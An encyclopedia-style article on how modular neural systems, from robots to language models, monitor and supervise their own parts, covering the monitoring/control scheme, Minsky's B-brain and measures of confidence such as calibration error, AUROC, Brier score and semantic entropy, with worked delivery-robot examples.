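# Self-assessment and self-supervision in modular neural systems

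## What it means for a modular system to assess and supervise itself

A modular neural system is made of parts that do separate jobs. At least some of these parts are neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connection strengths change with training. The system may be a robot, a language model (a program that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) combined with other software, or, in a looser sense, a brain. It assesses itself when one part estimates how well another is doing. It supervises itself when it uses such estimates to change what the other part does or learns.

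Interest in self-assessment is mostly practical. Neural networks make mistakes, often with no outward sign. A system that could predict which of its parts was about to fail could rely on a different part, slow down or request help. Psychologists study the same ability in people as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Modules and hierarchies

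A module is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and job, which an engineer can train, replace or switch off with limited effect on the rest. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) takes a criterion from the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described many stable complex systems as nearly decomposable. In such systems, interactions within a group of parts are stronger or faster than interactions between groups, so a change in one group does not spread at once to the others. A plug-in camera with its own recognition software easily meets this criterion, but a layer in the middle of a plain image-recognition network usually does not, because the layers after it have adapted to its exact output.

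One reason to use several modules is that a single method often fails. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot that copied structures of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes Minsky's recollection that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

Modules form a hierarchy when lower modules work on the task and higher modules take the state or output of the lower ones as input and act on those modules. Processing about the task is first-order, and processing about that processing is second-order. A higher module need not be larger or more intelligent than a lower one, and the same module can be higher than one module and lower than another.

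A system can also be hierarchical without being clearly modular. Innovations Report's *From robotics to animal motor-control systems* describes a robot by Yamashita and Tani. Earlier designs used an isolated module for each basic movement, such as touching or lifting an object, and higher-level gates to switch between them. Yamashita and Tani used one network with fast units, which responded quickly to changing inputs, and slow units, which changed more gradually. A hierarchy arose from the difference in speed. Because both kinds of unit belong to the same network, replacing the slow ones would probably disrupt the fast ones, so this is at best a borderline case of a modular system.

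### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels along office corridors might have a camera module that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from images, and a range-sensor module that estimates the same distance with a laser. A higher module combines the two estimates and brakes when the result falls below 2 metres.

The two lower modules fail in different places. Low sun on a polished floor dazzles the camera. The laser beam passes through a glass door, but the camera can detect the door's frame and handle. Suppose that the obstacle is 1.5 metres away in both places. The table shows, in metres, the higher module's weighted average of the two estimates.

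| | Camera | Range sensor | Equal weights | Camera 0.1, range sensor 0.9 | Camera 0.9, range sensor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun on the floor | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Glass door | 1.5 | 6.0 | 3.75 | 5.55 | 1.95 |

With equal weights the robot hits both obstacles, and each of the unequal weightings prevents only one collision. No fixed weighting prevents both, because the camera's weight has to be below 0.2 in the sun and above about 0.89 at the door. If the robot always acted on the shorter distance, it would avoid both obstacles, but it would also halt at every shadow that the camera module mistakes for a step. To do better, the higher module needs some indication of which lower module is likely to be wrong at the moment.

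Given such an indication, the higher module can do more than change the weights. It can stop using a module, for instance by ignoring the camera until the glare has passed. It can stop the whole robot and call a person, which is a form of deferral, meaning that the system passes a case on because confidence in the available answer is low. It can also change how a module learns. If the laser has proved dependable in bright corridors, the higher module can treat the laser's reading of 1.5 metres as correct and use the camera's error of 2.5 metres to adjust the camera module's connections.

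### Monitoring and control

The standard description of how a system assesses and supervises itself comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental processes into an object-level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which oversees it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level about the state of the object-level. Control is the flow down to the object-level, which starts, continues or ends an action there. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to the earpiece and mouthpiece of a telephone handset. Someone speaking into the mouthpiece learns nothing from it about the other end of the line. Control likewise brings back no information, so the system needs monitoring as a separate component.

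They added that the meta-level must contain a model of the object-level. They relied on a 1970 argument by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a system needs a model of a changing process to steer it from its present state to a goal. The model can be crude. For the delivery robot, a table of each sensor's typical error in sunny, dim and glass-walled corridors might be enough. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

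A student preparing for an exam illustrates the loop. The student first decides how well they need to know each item, allowing for some forgetting before the exam. After studying an item, they judge how well they know it. If the judgment falls short of the goal, they study the item longer, perhaps with a different technique, and judge again. They stop studying it when the judgment reaches the goal. The judging is monitoring, and the choices about time and technique are control.

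Nelson and Narens also drew three arrangements that lack something the scheme requires, and each has a counterpart in the robot:

- Control without monitoring: a timer switches the camera module off every day at dusk, whatever the camera is producing.
- Monitoring without control, which they likened to a spy: a recorder stores every disagreement between the sensors, but nothing on the robot uses the record.
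- A symmetric exchange, like two department chairmen discussing their departments: the camera and range-sensor modules swap estimates, and neither stands above the other.

The recorder is the easiest of these to mistake for self-assessment. Koch's analysis supports excluding it from the full scheme, because a change counts as reflexive only when the system's representation of itself plays a causal part in choosing or carrying out that change, and even an elaborate representation may have no effect. An engineer may find the recorder's log very useful, but the robot drives exactly as it would without the recorder.

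### Two meanings of self-supervision

In a modular system, self-supervision means that one part directs or trains another. The robot's higher module does this when it silences the camera module and when it uses the laser's distance measurements to correct that module.

"Self-supervision" sounds almost the same as "self-supervised learning", a better-known machine learning term for training a network on unlabelled data by hiding some of the data and having the network predict it. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and an image network may learn to fill in missing patches of a picture. The word "self" refers to the source of the correct answers, which come from the data instead of human labellers. The procedure doesn't require a second module or an estimate of any module's reliability. The robot's camera module could learn this way from hours of corridor video before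 the higher module existed.

The two meanings of self-supervision can overlap. Roboticists sometimes call a camera system self-supervised when it is trained on a laser's measurements, because no person supplied the labels. That training also counts as one part of the system supervising another. In each case, it is useful to ask whether one part of the system is acting on another or a network is only predicting hidden pieces of its data.

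The word "self" is also ambiguous unless the system's boundary is stated, as Koch insists it must be. If an outside trainer alters a network, the network has not modified itself. If the system is defined to include both the network and the training program, the same change counts as self-modification. Similarly, when a robot's higher module retrains its camera module, the robot as a whole supervises itself, but the camera module does not. If an engineer does the retraining instead, it counts as self-supervision only if the system includes the engineer.

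### From the B-brain to the mixture of experts

The idea of one part of a mind watching another entered artificial intelligence well before modern neural networks. Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, proposed a "two-brain" theory in which an A-brain receives signals from the world and acts on it, while a B-brain receives its signals from inside the A-brain and acts only there. Minsky thought B probably could not know what events in A meant in relation to the world, but could still recognise that A was going in circles, wandering or confused.

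Minsky was writing specifically about what he called censors, which suppress faulty thoughts, and he distinguished two kinds. The simpler kind stops a bad thought after it occurs. The other learns to recognise the states that usually precede the bad thought and steers away before it occurs, which requires a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory of what it has learned. His account of the second kind is an early description of what engineers now call failure prediction.

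*B-Brains*, a section of Minsky's later book *The Society of Mind*, extended B's work from suppression to teaching, either by altering A directly or by influencing how A learns. The section also contains a good objection. When the A-brain adds a long column of numbers, the activity inside it looks much like being stuck in a loop, so a B-brain that knows nothing of arithmetic might interrupt it. Ignorance of the task lets one overseer supervise many kinds of work, but it also causes false alarms. Minsky also warned that the whole system may become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely. He saw no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch the B-brain.

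At about the same time, a group at Fujitsu Laboratories put a two-part neural controller into working robots. In *Neurocomputer and its application to robot control*, Nagata, Sekiguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues (1988) joined two sub-networks through a short-term memory so that the controller could handle signals that unfold over time. They trained small mobile robots to play cops and robbers, and the robots learned habits such as capture and escape. In a 1990 design by Nagata, Sekiguchi and Asakawa, an "instinct" network holds the simple behaviours and drives the robot. It also outputs a vector (a list of numbers) describing its own activity. A "reason" network receives this vector together with signals from the surroundings, and sends back a second vector that selects among the behaviours. The reason network has no direct connection to the wheels, so it can act only through the instinct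 network.

This closely fits the Nelson and Narens scheme, including its two directions of flow. But the upward vector only describes what the lower network is doing, and doesn't estimate how likely that network is to be wrong. A year later, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts, in which a gating network learns how much weight to give each of several expert networks for a particular input.

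### The scheme in present-day systems

Current systems contain many parts of this scheme, but often not the full loop of monitoring and control. A confidence head, for example, is a small extra output on a language model, trained to estimate the probability that the model's answer is correct. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it provides monitoring but no control until another component uses its estimate.

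A cascade supplies the missing control. A small model answers first, and a rule passes the question to a larger model when the small one's confidence is too low. Both models work on the question, so both are lower modules. The higher module is the rule that decides between them, which may be a single line of code. A person can also take the larger model's place. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that answers "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key information about the patient is missing, and so sends the case to a clinician.

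A safety controller sits above a learned controller and takes over when the learned one is about to do something dangerous. On the delivery robot, it could be a circuit that cuts the motors whenever anything comes within half a metre. It acts on the lower modules without any estimate of their confidence, and it relies on a model of braking distances more than one of neural networks.

Most language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running programs, have a different kind of higher layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and keeps the cycle going. The harness controls the model, but whether it also monitors the model depends on the design. A harness that orders a second draft every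 time, however good the first one was, controls the model without monitoring it. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often apply the word "metacognition" to this kind of reflection and revision, which matches the psychological meaning only loosely.

### Whether the estimates can be trusted, and whether acting on them helps

An upward flow of information is useful only if the information is accurate, and the human evidence gives reason for caution. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure that they would recall it with 100% accuracy, but on the test they recalled only 49%. This shows that people can feel certain and be wrong about half the time. It doesn't measure human self-knowledge in general, because each item had only one study period and people do master material over repeated sessions.

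Nelson and Narens suggest one way such errors arise. Just after studying an item, a person still holds it in short-term memory and may judge from that how well it has been learned, although a later test will depend on long-term memory. Their preliminary results indicated that a short delay before the judgment made it more accurate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a related error. Answers that come to mind easily are often correct, but in hurried reasoning that ease can create an illusion of correctness. In both cases the monitor relies on a signal that usually, but not always, tracks success. A robot whose higher module judged the camera by the sharpness of its pictures could make the same mistake. Nelson and Narens propose studying the distortions in such self-reports, as an optician studies those of a telescope, and this advice also applies to machines.

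Whether the estimates are accurate and whether acting on them helps are separate questions. The students' control worked as intended, since they stopped when they judged that they had reached the goal, but their poor judgment made them stop too early. Good judgment doesn't always help either. If the robot meets a glass door in blinding sun, the higher module may correctly estimate that both sensors are unreliable but have no better option than stopping or calling someone. Those calls take up people's time, and a robot that calls too often delivers few parcels. To find out whether the higher module helps, an engineer has to run the robot with and without it and count both deliveries and collisions.

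## Confidence, uncertainty and reliability

The delivery robot's higher module needs an indication of which sensor is likely to be wrong now. Several numbers could provide this, and they are easy to confuse. For example, the chance that the camera module's current output is correct differs from the share of its outputs that were correct last year. A robot that uses the yearly figure will rely on the camera even in blinding sun.

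### Confidence and reliability

Confidence applies to a single output. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) defines it as the degree of belief that a particular choice was correct, given that choice, the internal states available and a model of how the world produces those states. If the camera module classifies a corridor as clear with a confidence of 0.9, it estimates a 0.9 probability that the corridor is clear. For a measurement such as a distance, the definition needs a tolerance, such as within 20 centimetres of the true value.

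Confidence is defined relative to the information available, so two parts of a system can have different confidence in the same output without either being wrong. For example, the camera module may assign its classification a confidence of 0.9, while a higher module that also receives the laser's reading assigns it 0.4.

Reliability is how often a module is correct, or how small its errors are, across many outputs and a stated range of conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions the claim covers) and evidence. The definition of failure alone can change the figure a good deal. Suppose the camera module gets 70 images right and 10 wrong, and defers on 20. Its reliability is 70% if deferrals count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 87.5%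 if they are left out. Pan and colleagues count a deferral as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, and they count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure.

When engineers change a model, its instructions or one of its tools, they have to retest the affected parts, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold.

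### Noise and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty is a broader term than confidence, and researchers usually divide it by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in a sensor. More training examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable data can reduce it.

A single confidence value does not show whether uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from a lack of information. Suppose a module has to predict the toss of a coin known to be fair. Its probability for heads should be 0.5. For a second coin, every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely at the start, so the probability for heads is also 0.5. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the second, so collecting data was useful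 only for the second coin.

People who step out of doorways at random are a source of aleatoric uncertainty for the robot. A glass-walled corridor unlike anything in the camera module's training data is a source of epistemic uncertainty. The robot could explore the new corridor at low speed and learn from it, but no amount of exploring would let it predict when the next door will open, though a sensor that detected footsteps behind the doors might. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends partly on which inputs a module has.

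A module's confidence can also be high when its training didn't cover the kind of input it receives. A network trained only on daylight images can misclassify a night image with a confidence of 0.99.

### Three ways to score confidence

A single outcome cannot show whether a confidence of 0.9 was appropriate, because a corridor with a 0.9 chance of being clear will sometimes be blocked. To evaluate a monitor, an engineer needs many outputs, the confidence attached to each, and a record of which were right.

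Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The engineer sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of outputs that were right:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of outputs, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the proportion of those that were right and cₖ their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals the proportion right in every bin.

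Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The engineer pairs every right output with every wrong one and counts how often the right output had the higher confidence:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × E)

R is the number of right outputs and E is the number of wrong ones. W is the number of pairs in which the right output had the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties. The result is 1 if every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to being right. The formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for ties, so a module with the same confidence in everything would get 0 instead of 0.5.

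The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean of (cᵢ − yᵢ)² over all outputs, where cᵢ is the confidence in output i, and yᵢ is 1 if that output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

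### Two modules that are right equally often

Modules A and B each classify 100 images and get 70 right. A's confidence is 0.70 every time. B's confidence is 0.99 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong.

| | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Right out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Confidence when right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.277 |
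| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

A's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 because 70% of the outputs with confidence 0.70 were right. B's is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277 if its two confidence values fall in separate bins, but 0.263 if they share a single bin from 0.90 to 1.00, so the ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier scores are 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for A and 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243 for B.

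A is better on both measures, but only B is much use to a supervisor. Suppose a person has time to check 30 of the 100 images. With B, they can check the 30 at 0.90 and catch every error. A gives no basis for choosing among the images, so the person has to pick 30 at random. Those will contain about 9 of the errors, and the other 21 will go through.

B's fault is also easy to repair. An engineer who has some cases with known answers can replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0, which reduces both the calibration error and the Brier score to 0. Rescaling cannot help A, because any rule that changes 0.70 changes it for right and wrong outputs alike.

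Splitting the Brier score into three terms shows this. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating cases with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on how often the module is right. The three terms are 0, 0 and 0.21 for A, and 0.243, 0.21 and 0.21 for B. B has the largest possible credit, but its penalty is larger still. Rescaling would remove the whole penalty.

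Calibration still matters when someone fixes a threshold in advance. If the robot defers whenever confidence is below 0.80, it will defer on all of A's outputs and none of B's, and all 30 of B's errors will get through. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which a software team blocks any code change that an automated reviewer flags as faulty with more than 85% confidence. At 90% confidence, the reviewer is right only 55% of the time, so the team blocks dozens of sound changes.

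Their summary score for predictability uses only the Brier score, so it would place A above B. They illustrate the Brier score with two agents for which it works well. One always has a confidence of 70%, and the other has 95% when right and 30% when wrong. In the example above, B would overtake A if B's confidence in wrong outputs fell from 0.90 to 0.83. The Brier score is a reasonable summary of confidence that people will use as is, but a poor guide to how useful that confidence could be after rescaling.

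In real systems, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on simulated customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models on both sets. Discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Looking only at calibration would therefore wrongly suggest that the agents had become better at flagging their own failures on GAIA.

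### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

AUROC has its own weakness in that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. On an easy task, the evidence is strong for most right answers and weak for the few wrong ones, so they are easy to tell apart. On a hard task, the evidence is weak for nearly all answers, which makes the right ones harder to distinguish from the wrong ones.

Psychologists measure how well someone performs a task with two alternatives by a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

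d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that in good light the camera module detects 84% of blocked corridors and raises a false alarm in 16% of clear ones, so its d′ is about 2. In dim light the figures are 69% and 31%, and d′ is about 1. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, and the module's confidence makes perfect use of it in both conditions, the AUROC is about 0.80 in good light and 0.66 in dim light. The AUROC falls because the module has less evidence to work with, but an engineer might mistake this for worse self-monitoring.

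Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence reflects all the evidence behind the decision and below 1 when some of that evidence is lost. In the example, the ratio is 1 in both lights. It can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives between the decision and the confidence rating.

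*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 sentences per model and task, M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the available evidence when rating its confidence. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across models and tasks. For example, Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech versus writing than DeepSeek had on positive versus negative, but a lower AUROC, in line with its lower d′.

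*Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) reported that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, and that it varies a lot when the same people take a test twice with the usual number of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepted such criticisms but found no clearly better alternative.

A more serious limit for language models is that meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives. A model asked for the capital of Australia can give any answer, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates from which to compute d′. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore measures the fraction by which knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Module A would score 0 and module B 1. Four small open models scored between 0.151 and 0.300 on trivia questions. Keeping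 only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base, which had the highest score, and by 17 for Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest. Gemma was still more accurate afterwards, at 80% against 74%, because it started from a higher accuracy. On these data, the new measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

All these measures depend on outputs being marked correctly, because a confident agent looks overconfident if its correct answers are marked wrong. In earlier versions of Cacioli's study, an automatic marker missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it failed to recognise answers inside longer sentences. After a correction, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models for how informative its confidence was. Rabanser and colleagues used 50 customer-service tasks, and an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of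 them. The agents looked better calibrated on the other 26 alone.

### Consistent failures

A module can be consistent and confident and still be unreliable. Suppose the camera module mistakes one particular poster for an open doorway every time, with a confidence of 0.99. If the robot relied on it, the robot would drive into the wall. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on a task by (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of repeated runs that succeed. Five failures in five runs give p = 0 and a perfect consistency of 1, while three successes in five runs give only 0.04. They chose this formula to keep consistency separate from accuracy, so a perfect score does not show that a module is reliable.

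Unlike a random failure, a consistent one can be handled with a fixed rule. Once an engineer has found the poster that causes it, the higher module can ignore the camera at that spot. But the poster is hard to find, because running the same image through the camera's module again only repeats the error. Trained models that use agreement among their own answers as a sign of accuracy can miss consistent errors for the same reason.

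### Which cases to count together

Suppose a robot's camera module is right 98% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night. Its overall reliability is 94% if nine in ten runs are by day, and 79% if half are at night. Both averages are correct, but for a run at ten in the evening the relevant figure is 60%.

Any single case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency of success, and the case itself does not determine which class to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The robot's next run, for example, belongs to the class of all its runs, the class of night runs, and the class of night runs past the glass door on a wet floor. The narrowest class looks the most relevant, but the robot may have made only three such runs, too few to estimate a success rate reliably. In practice, an engineer has to choose classes narrow enough to separate conditions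 with different failure rates and broad enough to contain enough cases to estimate those rates.

Measuring reliability overall rather than by condition can reverse a comparison between modules. Suppose camera X is right 95% of the time by day and 65% by night, while camera Y is right 92% and 60% of the time. X is better in both conditions. But if X does 80% of its runs at night and Y does 80% by day, their overall accuracy is 71% for X and about 86% for Y. A higher module that chose between them by overall accuracy would always pick Y, the worse camera.

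Records of self-driving cars raise a similar problem. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, from tests by four companies on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the events varied more from month to month than a simple model of independent failures allows. After a correction for this, the fall was indistinguishable from no change. These figures also count disengagements rather than crashes, so they measure reliability under only one definition of failure.

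A module's confidence can be right on average but wrong for every group of cases. Suppose module A's 100 images were split evenly between day and night, and A got 45 of the daytime images and 25 of the night images right. Its confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but 0.20 too low for the daytime images and 0.20 too high for the night images.

This version of A can be improved, though not by rescaling. A higher module that reads a light sensor can replace A's confidence with 0.90 by day and 0.50 by night. Calibration error remains 0 overall and is now also 0 for day and night separately. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.74. The gain comes entirely from information that A's own confidence did not contain, which is a good argument for monitoring a module from outside as well as using its own confidence.

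Averages also hide differences in discrimination. In Cacioli's data, Gemma's confidence removed about 15% of the uncertainty about correctness across all the trivia questions, but 28% for popular culture and only 8% for science and technology. Splitting the data further helps only up to a point. If every group holds a single output, that output is either right or wrong, so the only perfectly calibrated confidence is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one.

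### The parts of competence

Confidence and reliability describe how likely a module is to be right. Before handing over a whole task, a supervisor may also want to know whether the system can do the task at all, and if not, why. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines competence as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of a system for it to carry out tasks to a desired standard. The boundary of competence therefore depends on the standard as well as on the system. For example, the delivery company's camera module is competent only until dusk if it must be right 95% of the time, but also at night if 55% is enough.

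Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Sensors along the roads help the truck estimate where the gang is. The truck plans its route as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. A program called a solver searches this description for a good plan.

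An earlier approach required human experts to assign a confidence to every scenario in advance. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework with five factors, replaces those judgments with calculations. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) gives an early account of the framework, and *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that the calculations use information the system already has from setting up and solving the task.

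| Factor | Question | What lowers it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | A tighter deadline |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | A search that samples fewer possible futures |
| Model quality | Does the system's model match the world? | A coarser description of roads and times |
| Alignment quality | Has the system translated the user's wishes correctly? | Instructions that it may have misread |
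| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | Poor results on the same road network |

Outcome assessment is the easiest to compute. The system simulates its plan many times and compares each result with the standard. Let U be the average amount by which results beat the standard, counting the others as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counted the same way. In its simplest form the factor is

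outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

It runs from −1, when every simulated result falls short, to 1, when every result beats the standard.

Suppose that in 100 simulated deliveries the truck arrives 10 minutes early 80 times and 20 minutes late 20 times. U is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so outcome assessment is 4/12, or 0.33. Now suppose the bakery makes the deadline 5 minutes earlier. The 80 on-time deliveries are then only 5 minutes early, and the 20 late ones are 25 minutes late. U falls to 4, L rises to 5, and outcome assessment drops to −0.11. The probability of arriving on time is 0.80 in both cases, but outcome assessment changes because it also depends on how early or late the truck arrives.

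Outcome assessment is reliable only if the simulation is accurate. If the gang has found a shortcut that the truck's model lacks, the simulated deliveries will go well and outcome assessment will be too high. Model quality is meant to detect this error by comparing the model's predictions with what the sensors then measured. Roughly, outcome assessment covers noise, meaning chance events that the model includes, while model quality covers lack of knowledge, meaning the possibility that the model is wrong.

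Improving one factor can also lower another. A finer map improves model quality but gives the solver more possibilities to search, so solver quality may fall unless the truck gets more computing time. A single overall score would not show why it is low, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, more computing time can improve solver quality but does not correct a misunderstood instruction.

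So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed computations only for outcome assessment and solver quality, and have tested them on simulated deliveries. Their measures of model quality, alignment quality and past experience remain proposals. Alignment quality is particularly hard to compute because a system that has misinterpreted its instructions will probably rely on the same mistake when it checks its interpretation.

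## How a module can estimate where it will fail

A module can estimate its confidence from its own output probabilities, agreement among several answers, the distance between an input and the training data, or a second network trained to predict its errors. These methods differ considerably in how much computation they need. They also miss different failures, although all of them have trouble detecting a mistake that the module makes consistently and with high confidence.

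### Output probabilities

A network that chooses among a fixed set of classes first computes a score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose the delivery robot's camera module scores a view of the corridor 4 for "clear", 1 for "person" and 0 for "cart". The probabilities are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The module outputs "clear" and uses the highest probability, 0.936, as its confidence. This requires no extra computation, because the network calculates these probabilities anyway.

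Softmax compares only the classes the network has. If a dog is lying in the corridor, the probabilities of "clear", "person" and "cart" still add up to 1, and one may be very high. The network can also give a wrong output a high probability on familiar kinds of image. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, found that the confidence of right and wrong outputs overlapped considerably on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

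Even so, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the plain softmax value worked better overall than repeated runs, learned confidence scores and outlier detection. Their tests included corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes.

Their measure was the error rate among the outputs that remain after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose a module produces four outputs and only the third most confident is wrong. The error rates for keeping one, two, three and four outputs are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong output had been the least confident, the average would have been 0.063. Unlike AUROC, this measure also gets worse when a method makes the classifier less accurate. Some methods require retraining the classifier, and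 if the retrained version makes extra mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC can go up.

A language model has a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers often summarise these probabilities by their entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. Averaging it over an answer's tokens gives a rough confidence score that takes little compute. But this score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which are the same answer. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared signals that need no training. Token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.646, asking the model to state its uncertainty in words had 0.655, and the best signal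 had 0.736.

In small models, token entropy can fail completely as a signal of error. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models of about 0.4 to 1 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of question set and model pair. The models typically answered with a single letter or a "yes", giving it a probability above 0.999 whether or not it was correct.

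In these models, right and wrong answers had the same near-zero average entropy, so no threshold could separate them. If wrong answers had slightly more entropy than right ones, an engineer could put a threshold between them even though both were low. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, which limits the evidence, but a signal too weak to notice in 50 questions would not help a supervisor much.

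### Agreement among answers

Another approach is to get several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. An engineer can train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network many times with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. A language model picks each token partly at random, so sampling several answers from it is enough.

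Suppose five camera networks estimate the distance to an obstacle. Estimates of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 metres suggest that the input determines the answer fairly well, while estimates of 0.9, 1.5, 2.2, 3.1 and 4.0 metres suggest that it doesn't.

For text, the comparison has to ignore differences in wording, so semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and applies the entropy formula to the groups. In one of Mudgal's examples, a small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five samples.

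In this example, if "D" had almost all the probability, nearly every sample should have been "D", especially since Mudgal's sampling rule discards unlikely tokens. The single answer and the five samples may have come from somewhat different conditions. If so, the token probabilities are more informative than the study suggests.

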